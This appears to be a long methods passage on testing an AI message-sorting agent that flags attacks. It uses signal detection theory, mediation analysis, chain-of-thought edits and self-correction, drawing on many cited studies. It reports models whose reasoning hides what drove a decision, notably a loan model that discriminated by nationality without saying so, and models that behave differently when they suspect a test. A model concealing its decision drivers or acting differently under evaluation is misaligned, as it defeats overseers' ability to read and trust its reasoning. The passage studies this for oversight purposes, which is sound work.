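Because the sorter can be copied, the tester could also run the same 200 harmless messages through every arm. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error for such paired data as the standard deviation of the per-message differences divided by √n. Suppose the sorter flags 40 messages only without the report, 4 only with it, and 40 both times. The difference is still −18 points, but the margin of error falls from 9 points to 6 because every arm now gets the same mix of easy and hard messages.

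### Less alarmed or better at telling threats apart

The report also lowered detections, from 90% to 78%. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, can show whether the sorter became better at distinguishing attacks or only less willing to flag anything. It treats the sorter as if it gave each message a threat score and flagged every message above a threshold. The scores of harmless and hostile messages form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With H for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate:

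d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A negative c means the sorter flags readily. If a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite, so testers usually add half a case to each count and one case to each total.

With no report, z(0.90) = 1.28 and z(0.40) = −0.25, so sensitivity (d′) is about 1.53 and the criterion (c) is −0.51. With the report, z(0.78) = 0.77 and z(0.22) = −0.77, so d′ is 1.54 and c is 0. The sorter now labels fewer items as threats but is no better at telling threats from non-threats. The margin of error is about 0.20 for the change in c and 0.40 for the change in d′, so the experiment could have missed a modest change in sensitivity.

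The unchanged sensitivity also raises doubts about the sorter's promise. Looking up senders should give it new information, and useful information should move the two curves apart. Either the sorter made few extra lookups or the results did not help, and the tool log can show which.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) found a similar pattern with real models. The study gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts and counted refusing an unsafe request as a detection. Every model refused more readily under prompts about refusing than under prompts about answering directly. The kind of prompt explained about 29% of the otherwise unexplained variation in the criterion, but only 8% for sensitivity. These prompts correspond to the outside-instruction arm, so the results do not show that self-reports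 would have the same effect.

Whether the sorter has improved depends on how common attacks are and how harmful each kind of error is. If 1% of messages are hostile, then among 10,000 messages the report prevents 1,782 false alarms and causes 12 more missed attacks. That is an improvement unless a missed attack is more than about 149 times as harmful as a false alarm. If half the messages are hostile, as in the experiment, the threshold drops to 1.5 times.

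The formulas for d′ and c assume equally wide curves, which may be wrong for language models. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found unequal widths in every model it tested, with ratios from 0.52 to 0.84. If the sorter's ratio were 0.6, with the hostile messages more spread out, cutting false alarms to 22% by changing only the threshold would have left detections at about 83%. The observed 78% would then suggest slightly worse discrimination, though 200 messages are too few to confirm this. The tester could also borrow a check from *Represented but misread* (2026), which added a sentence stating that 20%, 50% or 80% of the items belonged to the target class. If the theory fits, this should move the criterion and leave sensitivity unchanged.

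The criterion also reflects preferences unrelated to threats. A model may favour one answer word, so *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked models whether to act and then reversed the wording so that "No" meant acting. A report containing the word "attack" might likewise make the sorter avoid that label. Repeating part of the experiment with labels such as "A" and "B", and swapping their meanings, would reveal this.

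### Direct and indirect effects

The report might reduce false alarms by leading the sorter to check more senders, or by making it less willing to flag messages whatever the checks find. Causal mediation analysis divides a total effect into parts like these. Let R be 1 with the report and 0 without it. Let M be the mediator, here all the text that enters the context between the new message and the verdict, including reasoning and lookup results. M(1) is the text that arises with the report, M(0) is the text that arises without it, and Y(r, m) is 1 if the sorter flags the message under report setting r and intermediate text m. In this notation, the definitions that Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives are:

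Total effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

Controlled direct effect at m = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

Natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

Natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

E stands for the average over messages and repeated runs. For the controlled direct effect, the tester fixes the intermediate text at one chosen version, such as a lookup that confirms the sender. For the natural direct effect, the tester runs the sorter without the report, saves its reasoning and lookups, copies them into a context with the report, and asks only for the verdict. For the natural indirect effect, the tester copies the reasoning from a run with the report into a context without it.

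Suppose the false alarm rate is 34% with the report and the reasoning from the run without it, and 27% with no report and the reasoning from the run with it. These figures are also invented. The natural direct effect is 34 − 40 = −6 points, and the natural indirect effect is 27 − 40 = −13 points. They add up to −19, while the total effect is −18. The two can differ because the report's effect may depend on the reasoning that accompanies it. Pearl shows that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change keeps the report but switches to the reasoning from the run without it, which raises false alarms from 22% to 34%, or 12 points, and −6 − 12 = −18.

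In studies of people, researchers can rarely observe both versions of the mediator, because they would have to test the same person twice from the same starting point, so they rely on assumptions instead. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) uses one called sequential ignorability. It requires that the treatment is as good as random given people's background characteristics, and that the mediator is as good as random given those characteristics and the treatment. Random assignment can guarantee the first condition, but *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) stresses that no randomisation can enforce the second.

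The assumption is easier to defend when the subject is a language model agent. The probabilities of the agent's verdict depend only on its weights and its context, so once the tester fixes the message, the report and all the intermediate text, no hidden factor could have influenced both the text and the verdict. This argument fails if M leaves out any of that text. For example, if the tester recorded only the number of lookups, reasoning that expresses alarm could both reduce the lookups and lead to a flag. The argument also fails if the model's provider hides the reasoning.

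Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used this method to study hints. They told models that a Stanford professor favoured an option, right or wrong, that differed from the model's own answer, then swapped the chains of thought written with and without the hint. In three small models, the chains of thought carried part of the hint's effect even when they did not mention the hint. However, pairing a report with reasoning written without it may create a context unlike any the agent would produce, so the swap could change the mechanism it is meant to measure.

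### Confounds that remain

Testers usually ask for a self-report after a bad run, and bad runs are partly bad luck. If the sorter's long-run false alarm rate is 40%, a session with seven false alarms in ten harmless messages will be followed, on average, by one with four, whether or not the sorter gives a self-report. This regression to the mean can make a useless report look effective in a before-and-after comparison. It does not bias a comparison between randomly assigned arms, because every arm starts after the same bad run. Giving an agent several attempts causes a related error. In Verma's experiment, allowing up to eight fresh attempts raised the smallest Qwen model's success rate from 56.6% to 74.9% without any feedback.

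A report may also help because it gives the model more tokens to compute with. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), one model's accuracy on a two-fact addition task rose from 27.3% to 35.6% when it read 50 counting tokens before answering. The filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer. The sorter's report comes before each new message, so its length alone should matter little. If the sorter repeats the report before every verdict, the sorter in the placebo arm has to repeat its placebo text in the same place. The tester should also record how long the sorter reasons in each arm. Any extra reasoning caused by the report is part of the report's effect, but an operator could perhaps get the same benefit by asking for longer reasoning directly.

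Cases that are not independent make results look more certain than they are. Suppose each arm's 200 harmless verdicts came from only 20 messages, judged ten times each. If verdicts on the same message had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large as the simple formula assumes. The margin on the total effect would grow from 9 points to 21, enough to include zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, corrects for this by adding the covariances within each group to the squared standard error:

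SE² = SE²(simple) + (1/n²) × Σ over groups, Σ over i ≠ j in the group, of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are scores from the same group and s̄ is the overall average. The tester could instead use a bootstrap that resamples whole messages with all their verdicts. With few groups, either method can give intervals that are too narrow, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that represents the grouping.

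Verdicts that follow the same report are also dependent, though less obviously, because they share its wording. In the worked example, all 400 verdicts in the own-report arm follow the same sentence, so the interval applies only to that sentence. Another confession from the same sorter might do better or worse. To generalize to the sorter's self-reports, the tester needs many separately generated reports and should also resample the verdicts in groups by report.

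Finally, the sorter may behave differently because it recognises a test. An inbox in which half the messages are attacks is suspicious, and a confession followed by many borderline messages may be more so. If the report itself makes the sorter suspect a test, random assignment does not remove the problem, because the suspicion differs between arms. The tester can show transcripts from each arm to a separate copy of the model, ask whether they come from a test, and compare the answers. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) traced the cause of such suspicion by summarising tasks from the institute's everyday use of Claude Code, a coding agent, and rerunning them in a test environment. If a model is more suspicious of the rerun than of the original, the environment is more likely than the task to be the cause.

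### Persistence and transfer

A self-report's effect on the next message may fade by the hundredth. To measure persistence, the tester lets each copy of the sorter work through a long queue and compares the arms at set points, such as the 1st, 10th and 100th messages. Verdicts within one queue are no longer independent, so the margin of error depends on the number of queues, not the number of messages. If the deployed sorter has its conversation summarized or starts new sessions with stored notes, some of the test queues should include the same step.

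A difference can last even if the sorter no longer responds to the report, because the report may have changed the first few verdicts, which then stay in the context and influence later ones. The tester can check this by deleting the report from half of the queues after the tenth message. If the difference persists in those queues, the earlier verdicts and reasoning are sustaining it.

Transfer tests measure how widely the effect applies. The sorter's report is about threats in general, so it might also reduce false alarms for login alerts or voicemail transcripts. The tester should include a task that the report shouldn't affect, such as sorting messages by language. A change there would suggest that the report makes the sorter generally more hesitant or more agreeable.

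### Replaying logged situations

The operator of a deployed agent can run a reduced version of the experiment with two arms. They draw a random sample from the harness's logs of points where the sorter was about to judge a message with its report in the context. For each point, they rebuild the context, make a second copy without the report or any paraphrase of it, and run both copies several times with the tools disconnected from the real mailbox. They can use stored results for any lookup in the log but have to simulate the others.

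The operator has to compare the two sets of reruns with each other. If the operator samples only logged mistakes and compares the reruns with the log, regression to the mean will make both sets look improved. The model version and settings should also match those in the log, since the provider may have updated the model in the meantime.

Which effect the replay measures depends on the moment chosen. At the first verdict after the report, deleting the report shows its total effect on that verdict. At later points, both copies still contain verdicts that the report may have influenced, so the replay shows only the direct effect of keeping the report in the context. A weak effect at the fiftieth message therefore doesn't rule out a strong one at the first.

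Real logs contain few attacks. If 1% of messages are hostile, 1,000 logged situations include about ten attacks, which is too few to estimate the change in detections, although the roughly 990 harmless messages are enough to estimate the change in false alarms. The operator can insert known attacks from other sources into logged contexts to find out whether the report makes the sorter miss more of them. If there is room for a third copy of each situation, it should present the report's words as an instruction from the operator, because an instruction that works as well as the report can go straight into the system prompt.

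## Editing an agent's reasoning before it acts

The replay measures how a report in the context affects the sorter's verdict, but the sorter also writes reasoning between reading a message and judging it. In that reasoning, the sorter may repeat the report, argue against it or never mention it. A tester can find out which sentences affect the verdict by stopping the sorter partway through its reasoning, editing what it has written and then having it act.

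### Ways to edit the reasoning

The standard ways to edit a model's reasoning come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant multiple-choice questions from eight tests and collected its reasoning. They then truncated the reasoning, corrupted it, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler, and asked for the answer again. Later researchers also moved reasoning from one situation to another and inserted single sentences into it.

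| Edit | Procedure | If the action changes | If the action stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut the reasoning after a chosen sentence and ask for the action | The missing text would have affected the action | The prompt and the earlier text were enough |
| Corruption | Put an error into the reasoning | The model used the altered content | The model ignored the content, or it repaired the error |
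| Paraphrase | Have another model reword the text | The exact wording mattered | The meaning was probably enough |
| Filler | Replace the text with meaningless tokens | The content mattered | The model did not need the content |
| Transplant | Use reasoning from a different situation | The action depends on the reasoning as well as the prompt | The prompt outweighed the reasoning |
| Insertion | Add one sentence | That sentence can redirect the action in this context | The model had settled on an action, or it discounted the sentence |

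The effect of truncation varied widely between tests. On three sets of school-level science questions, the reasoning changed the assistant's answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. Lanham and colleagues summarised these results with a measure of roughly how often cutting the reasoning short changed the answer, averaged over all the places where they cut it. It was 0.44 for AQuA and 0.02 for the easiest science questions.

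For the corruption test, another model put a plausible mistake into one sentence of the assistant's reasoning, and the assistant continued from there. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The other model changed 24% to 20%, and the assistant then calculated 6% instead of 7.2% and chose a different option. The averages again ranged widely, from 0.52 for AQuA to 0.07 for the easiest science questions.

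Paraphrasing the reasoning barely affected accuracy, which suggests that the assistant's choice of words did not contain useful hidden information. The model that wrote the paraphrases could not see the question, so it could not have added a better answer. Filler did not improve accuracy, though *Reading Between the Dots* later found that it can help a newer model.

These edits test whether the reasoning affects what the model does, though researchers often call the result faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava, for example, use a version of the filler test that replaces the whole chain of thought with a single ellipsis, and they count the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues are more careful, noting that reasoning written after the model has reached its conclusion could still correctly describe how the model got there.

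The effect of the reasoning depended on the model as well as the task. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. The larger model could often answer correctly without reasoning, so reasoning made less difference to its answers. A capable sorter may also be able to classify an ordinary calendar invitation without reasoning, in which case its reasoning would have little influence on the verdict.

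### Finding the point where the choice settles

Cutting off an agent's reasoning at many points and asking for its action each time shows how its preference develops. Okcu and colleagues did this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in their grid world. The model has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. At each step it is shown the whole grid and whether it holds the key, but nothing about its earlier moves. It then reasons and chooses left, right, up or down.

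The researchers cut the reasoning at up to 80 places per decision, added a short text that forced an answer, and read off the probabilities of the four directions. They defined the commitment point as the earliest cut after which the preferred direction never changes:

k* = min { k : âⱼ = âₖ for every j ≥ k }

Here âₖ is the most probable direction at cut k. Across 1,276 decisions, this preferred direction changed six times on average before the commitment point, which came at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify the sentence in which the model stated its final choice. The preferred direction had settled before that sentence in all but one of these decisions, by a median of 523 tokens.

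A tester can locate this point only in hindsight. Even when the model gave its eventual direction a probability above 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance that its preference would change again.

The same method could show whether the sorter's self-report comes too late to matter. Suppose the tester forces a verdict after each sentence and gets these (invented) probabilities:

| Latest sentence in the sorter's reasoning | Probability of "attack" |
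|---|---|
| None yet | 0.45 |
| "The subject line says the account will close today." | 0.71 |
| "I don't recognise the sender's domain." | 0.90 |
| "I tend to assume threats, so I should look for evidence." | 0.87 |
| "The link still looks suspicious." | 0.93 |

The preferred verdict has been "attack" since the first sentence, and the self-report lowers its probability by only three points. But the self-report might lead the sorter to request a lookup of the sender, and the result could change the verdict. The tester should check this by also forcing a choice between requesting the lookup and giving a verdict immediately.

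### What reasoning does before and after that point

Okcu and colleagues also examined whether reasoning helps the model act on what it already represents about the grid. They estimated its beliefs with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. They then defined the belief-action gap as the value the model gives up by not choosing the best action under those beliefs:

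R = max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

Here a is the chosen action, T(s, a) is the state it leads to from state s, g is the value the model seems to place on a state, and E averages over the states the model might believe it is in. In the paper's constructed example, the best action is worth 3.95 and the chosen one 2.47, so the gap is 1.48. Across 3,194 real decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the probes located the agent less accurately after reasoning. Reasoning seems to have improved the match between beliefs and actions without making the beliefs more accurate. The gap is only a rough measure, because the researchers inferred g from the model's choices, and the resulting value model predicted only 45% of post-reasoning actions in states it had not seen.

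The model's answers to separate questions about the grid were also only weakly related to changes in its preference. Of 682 changes in the preferred direction, only 14 coincided with a change in whether any of six answers was correct. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers remained correct. In the three clearest examples, the model correctly reported a wall and then walked into it. These come from a set of 13 decisions that the researchers assembled mainly to study failures, so they don't show how common such errors are.

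Question answering provides more evidence that models keep reasoning after their answer has settled. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to predict a model's final answer from part of its reasoning: a forced answer, a probe, and a second model that read only the text. On MMLU, a test that relies mostly on recall, the forced answer and the probe often revealed the final answer almost immediately, well before the text did. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall a term and went through all four options three times, though the probe had been over 90% confident from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the three methods improved at more similar rates, so the text was a better guide to where the decision stood. This difference between the tests was large for DeepSeek-R1 and smaller for gpt-oss-120b.

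Second thoughts in the written reasoning partly reflected real uncertainty. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation about twice as often when the probe was not highly confident throughout. But Boppana and colleagues found that these passages did not consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's prediction. If the sorter writes "wait, I may be assuming a threat", a tester would still have to compare forced verdicts before and after that sentence to see whether anything changed.

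Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the single sentence that raised a model's confidence most:

i* = argmax over i of (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁)

Here pᵢ is the model's confidence in its preferred answer after i sentences. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest and came 43–68% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the test. For a Gemma 4 model, the largest rise came 13–23% of the way through. Okcu and colleagues found a more gradual process in gpt-oss-20b. Differences in the tasks may explain the discrepancy, since one line of working can settle a mathematics problem, but the definitions also differ. The largest rise in confidence always occurs at a single sentence, whereas the last change of preference can come after the preferred answer has switched back and forth for many sentences.

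To check that the text after this sentence mattered less, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition mathematics.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, edits up to the boundary | Answer unchanged, edits after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the researchers' conclusion. When they altered the earlier numbers, the model had only the text up to the boundary, but when they altered the later ones, it still had the earlier working intact. Heavy corruption of the later text changed 28% of the answers, so the model must have been using some of that text. The researchers caution that the later text may also have uses their test doesn't detect, such as supporting a later turn in the conversation. They excluded problems that the model could solve without reasoning and did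 not test agents that use tools.

### Transplanted reasoning and inserted sentences

Truncation only removes text, so to test whether an action follows the content of the reasoning, Okcu and colleagues combined the grid from one decision with the start of the reasoning from another, the donor, in which the model had moved in a different direction. They cut the donor's reasoning at about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length and forced the model to choose immediately.

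At all three transplant lengths, the model favoured the donor's direction across 396 mismatched pairs, giving it an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, against 0.13 to 0.17 for the direction it had originally chosen on the grid in the prompt. The prompt still had some influence. With the longest transplants, the model's top choice matched the reasoning's direction in 69% of mismatched pairs, compared with 98.5% when the reasoning and the grid belonged together. In a related check, telling the model to ignore the mismatched reasoning changed the forced action in only 5.8% of cases.

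A transplant can change both the supposed facts and the conclusions in the model's reasoning. About two-thirds of the model's sentences before the commitment point describe the grid, so the donor text probably misstated the agent's position. The result shows that the model acts on the content of its reasoning, but not whether the supposed facts or the conclusions made the difference.

In a second, more precise experiment, the researchers stopped the model at 240 points and added one sentence that told it to double-check and then named its second choice as the correct move. The table covers the 201 cases in which the model eventually took a direction other than this second choice.

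| Probability of the eventual direction before the edit | Cases that switched to the inserted direction |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

A sentence of similar form that named no direction changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases, so the effect came mostly from the sentence's content. The model was harder to redirect once it strongly favoured an action, even after the researchers accounted for how far the reasoning had progressed.

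These figures probably overstate what a general self-report could do, because the inserted sentence named an exact move. The researchers also made the model act immediately, so it could not recheck the grid and reject the suggestion. A tester could adapt the experiment to the sorter by inserting its self-report in some copies, "I should read this message carefully" in others, and "the correct verdict here is harmless" in the rest. The effect of the self-report should fall between the other two, and where it falls would show how much guidance the self-report gives.

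### Editing activations instead of text

A tester with access to the model's weights can edit its activations instead of the text. Okcu and colleagues edited the activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning before the forced answer. They could predict fairly well from these activations how decisively the model favoured one direction (a rank correlation of 0.77), but the edits gave little control over which direction it chose.

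The first intervention was steering, which means adding a pattern of activation associated with a target direction. The model switched to the target in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random pattern of equal size. Replacing a few dimensions of the activations with those from another decision never produced the intended switch, but replacing the activations of all 12 tokens produced it in 20.8% of cases.

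Text affects a model only through the activations it produces, so these results don't show that text controls actions and activations do not. The comparison was also uneven, because a transplant replaced all the reasoning up to the cut and the inserted sentence named the desired move, while the activation edits altered at most 12 tokens, usually only in part. The researchers also had no steering pattern already known to work in this model, so they could not tell whether the method had failed or the activations didn't matter. A tester may be able to use a probe to read a preference from activations that are a poor place to change it. Text edits are also easier to relate to self-reports, since an operator can change the sorter's notes but will rarely edit its activations.

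### When reasoning carries a bias without naming it

Editing an agent's reasoning can show that the reasoning affects a decision, even if it misrepresents what drove that decision. In *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), researchers trained a small language model to act as a loan officer, rewarding it for approving Canadian applicants and rejecting American ones. After training, its recommendations followed this rule in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases, but its reasoning never gave nationality as a factor. Instead, it described the same finances differently. When two applicants who differed only in nationality each spent $1,090 more than they earned, the model called the shortfall a minor concern for the Canadian and a high default risk for the American.

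The researchers took 1,200 cases in which the reasoning did not mention nationality and switched the nationality in the application while keeping the reasoning fixed. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. Most of nationality's effect therefore seemed to pass through the reasoning, in the sense of the mediation analysis described earlier.

A commenter on the study suggested instead that the model may have decided as soon as it read the nationality, written a rationalisation to fit, and then read the decision back from that text. Relying on a long text that points one way may be easier for a model than picking out a single word in the prompt. On this view, the model might stop relying on the text if it became an unreliable record of the decision.

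The researcher who ran the experiments largely agreed and tried letting the model add to the fixed reasoning before it answered. The share of unchanged recommendations fell to 75%. In one case, the model had listed several reasons for rejection, then added that the applicant's income was relatively high and approved the loan. When the researcher deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model write a new one, about 37% of the recommendations stayed the same.

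Both interpretations accept that the text influenced the final recommendation, but they disagree about whether the decision came before the text. Fixing the text cannot settle that. In either case, an operator who read the reasoning would not have learned about the bias. Likewise, a sorter that flags links might always write about urgent wording, and deleting those remarks could change its verdicts even though the links had prompted them.

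Asking the model about the edited text may not help either. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao and colleagues, 2026) injected text into models' reasoning and then questioned them about the result. The models tended to invent unrelated explanations instead of acknowledging the injected text.

### When the edit changes the process

All of these tests assume that a model treats edited reasoning much as it treats its own. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) present evidence against this assumption in *Schrödinger's CoT*. They had gpt-oss-20b add pairs of three-digit numbers, using 256 chains of thought in a standard format. For 111 + 435, the steps are 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541 and 541 + 5 = 546. They might change the second 511 to 611 and see what sum the model writes next. If it calculates from the edited number, it should write 641.

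Across five kinds of steps, the model's output matched the edit only 39.3% of the time. Even when the model just had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered number only about half the time. The obvious interpretation is that much of the written arithmetic did not affect the model's output.

Further edits complicated that conclusion. The intermediate sum of 511 appears twice in the reasoning, first as the result of one step and then as the start of the next. The table shows how often the next sum matched the edit, depending on which copies the researchers changed.

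| Number changed | Next sum matched the edit |
|---|---|
| First copy only | 9.4% |
| Second copy only | 21.1% |
| Both copies | 100% |

The model relied completely on the two copies when they agreed, but usually used other information, perhaps the original question, when they disagreed. The final answer followed the same pattern. Changing only the last copy of the sum never changed the answer, but changing the last two copies changed it in 99.2% of cases.

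Two more experiments examined what happens inside the model, which processes each token through a series of layers. A mechanism called attention determines how much each layer draws on earlier tokens. In the first experiment, the researchers altered the internal representation of the number at one layer at a time. After edits at layers 5 to 19, the model mostly gave the sum that matched the altered number. After earlier or later edits, it mostly did not. This suggests that the first few layers detect the inconsistency, and that an edit made after them goes undetected.

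Next, the researchers fixed the attention patterns in advance. With patterns copied from runs on unedited problems, the model's next sum matched the edit 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when attention could adjust freely and 14.7% with patterns copied from other edited runs. The last condition is a control, which shows that fixing the attention doesn't by itself make the model follow an edit. Kang, Musker and colleagues conclude that the model detects the edit and shifts to other sources of information. The model may therefore normally depend on a written step but stop depending on it when a researcher changes it.

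This evidence is strongest for one step, the second addition. Fixing the attention had weaker effects at most other steps, and at one copying step it made the model follow the edit less often. The task is also easy enough for the model to solve without written reasoning, so it always had another way to reach the correct answer. A smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 followed the edits far more often. The study still shows that a model's failure to follow an edit is weak evidence that it was ignoring its reasoning, though it doesn't show that every edit triggers such a shift.

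The researchers also let gpt-oss-20b continue writing after an edit and labelled 60 of the results by hand. In 73% of them, the model pointed out the error and corrected it. In 3%, it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In 23%, it reached the right answer without first acknowledging the error, either by adding a step that compensated for it or by stating the correct sum. A model that finds and fixes a mistake is using its reasoning, but the corruption test treats its unchanged final answer as a sign that it is not.

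### What an edit can still establish

Edits remain useful if the tester limits the conclusion to the text and context they tested. If the sorter raises more false alarms when the tester removes a self-report from its reasoning or swaps it for placebo text, the report affects the sorter's verdicts in that context, whatever the internal mechanism. Inserting a report that the sorter did not write supports only the narrower conclusion that such text could affect the verdict if it were present.

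An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret. The sorter may have ignored the report, settled on its verdict before the report, found the same advice elsewhere in the context, or rejected the edit as an error. The tester can rule out some of these explanations by requiring a verdict both before and after the report, and by editing every copy and paraphrase of the report together.

A model may be less likely to reject an altered self-report than an altered sum. The sum of 511 and 30 is 541, so changing a digit makes it wrong, but nothing in the sorter's context determines exactly what its self-report should say. The sorter is more likely to reject the opposite report, "I tend to overlook threats", because it conflicts with the operator's correction of two false alarms. If that report has no effect, the tester should repeat the comparison with a replacement that fits the correction, such as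 a remark about misreading dates.

The tester should also run each edit twice, once with an immediate verdict and once with further reasoning allowed. The first run shows the edit's effect before further reasoning can undo it, and the second is closer to normal use. If a self-report changes the immediate verdict but the difference disappears after a few more sentences of reasoning, the operator should not expect the self-report to prevent many false alarms.

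## Asking a model to review and correct its own answer

In self-correction, the model reviews and revises its own output, with or without outside feedback, whereas in the editing experiments a tester changes the output. Usually the model answers, writes a critique of its answer, and then answers again with the critique in its context. The critique is a self-report about what the model has just done. An operator could add self-correction to the sorter by asking after every verdict, "Could you be assuming a threat? Review your verdict and give a final one."

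### Counting what a review changes

Accuracy before and after a review can hide most of what happened, because corrections and new mistakes cancel out. Suppose that the sorter judges 100 messages, reviews every verdict, and gets these (invented) results:

| | Right after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| **Right at first** | 58 | 12 |
| **Wrong at first** | 12 | 18 |

The sorter changed 24 verdicts, 12 from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong, so its accuracy stayed at 70%. An operator who read only the 12 successful corrections, each with a sensible explanation, would think the review was working. If a question has more than two possible answers, some of the answers counted as wrong both times may also have changed, from one wrong answer to another.

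Rates make it easier to predict what a review will do elsewhere. Let a be the accuracy before the review, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. Then:

accuracy after review = a + f(1 − a) − ba

The review helps only if the starting accuracy, a, is below f / (f + b). In the example, f is 12/30 (40%) and b is 12/70 (17%), so the break-even accuracy is 70%. With the same rates, a sorter that started at 50% would rise to 61%, but one that started at 90% would fall to 79% because it would have few errors to fix and many right answers to break.

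On *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science problems, self-correction improved 233 answers and worsened 342 across five models that did not use extended reasoning. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones. In about 70% of cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised something that was correct. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had most often repeated it.

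The wording of the request can also lead a model to change its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes a model that drops a right answer when a user merely objects from one that fixes a wrong answer when it receives relevant evidence. The operator's question to the sorter contains no evidence, but it hints that the verdict should be "harmless". The sorter might change its verdict to "harmless" for real attacks too, so the tester should also try a neutral request, such as "Review your verdict."

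### From Self-Refine to reasoning models

Madaan and colleagues (2023) popularised self-correction with *Self-Refine*, in which a model repeatedly critiques and rewrites its own output. Huang and colleagues (2023) then found, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, that models often failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. In some earlier successes, an experimenter who knew the right answer had stopped the process when the model reached it. This keeps the model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one, but the operator of a deployed agent can't do it without already knowing the answer. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train models directly to correct themselves. Their method, SCoRe, has the model make two attempts and gives it extra reward when the second corrects a wrong first attempt.

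Current reasoning models often review their work without being asked, writing "wait" or "let me check" in their chain of thought. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking for a separate review still helps. The table shows some of the results for two of the five models. In the logic puzzles, the model has to find true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions.

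| Model and test | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 17.9% | 0.0% | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard reasoning (multiple choice) | 12.8% | 13.3% | 35.0% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, logic puzzles | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, hard reasoning (multiple choice) | 4.0% | 2.9% | 84.0% | 85.1% |

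The 2023 finding no longer holds as a general rule. When Stav and colleagues pooled results across models, self-correction significantly improved performance on every test, but the gains depended a lot on the task. Solutions to logic puzzles are hard to find but easy to check, and on these puzzles no model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong. On the hard reasoning questions, Haiku changed more than a quarter of its answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and its score did not improve. Within that benchmark, the average gain tended to be larger for types of question with answers that were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). The sorter would therefore probably be better at reviewing whether a sender's address is on the staff list than whether a message sounds threatening.

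A very high revision rate is a warning sign. In Codenames, a game where one player gives a partner one-word clues, Haiku replaced its clue in about 99% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The request apparently led it to change its clue almost regardless of how good the first one was.

### Separating the critique from the second attempt

A model that answers twice will change some answers even if its critique is worthless. Suppose that it gets question i right with probability pᵢ on each attempt, and that its second attempt ignores the first. Then:

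P(wrong, then right) = (1 − pᵢ)pᵢ

P(right, then wrong) = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

A second attempt by itself should fix as many answers as it breaks, because a wrong answer followed by a right one is as likely as the reverse. If the critique helps, the model should fix clearly more than it breaks. On the hard reasoning questions, Haiku fixed 12.8% and broke 13.3%, about what a second attempt alone would produce. Its critiques may still have had some effect, since useful ones could have cancelled out harmful ones.

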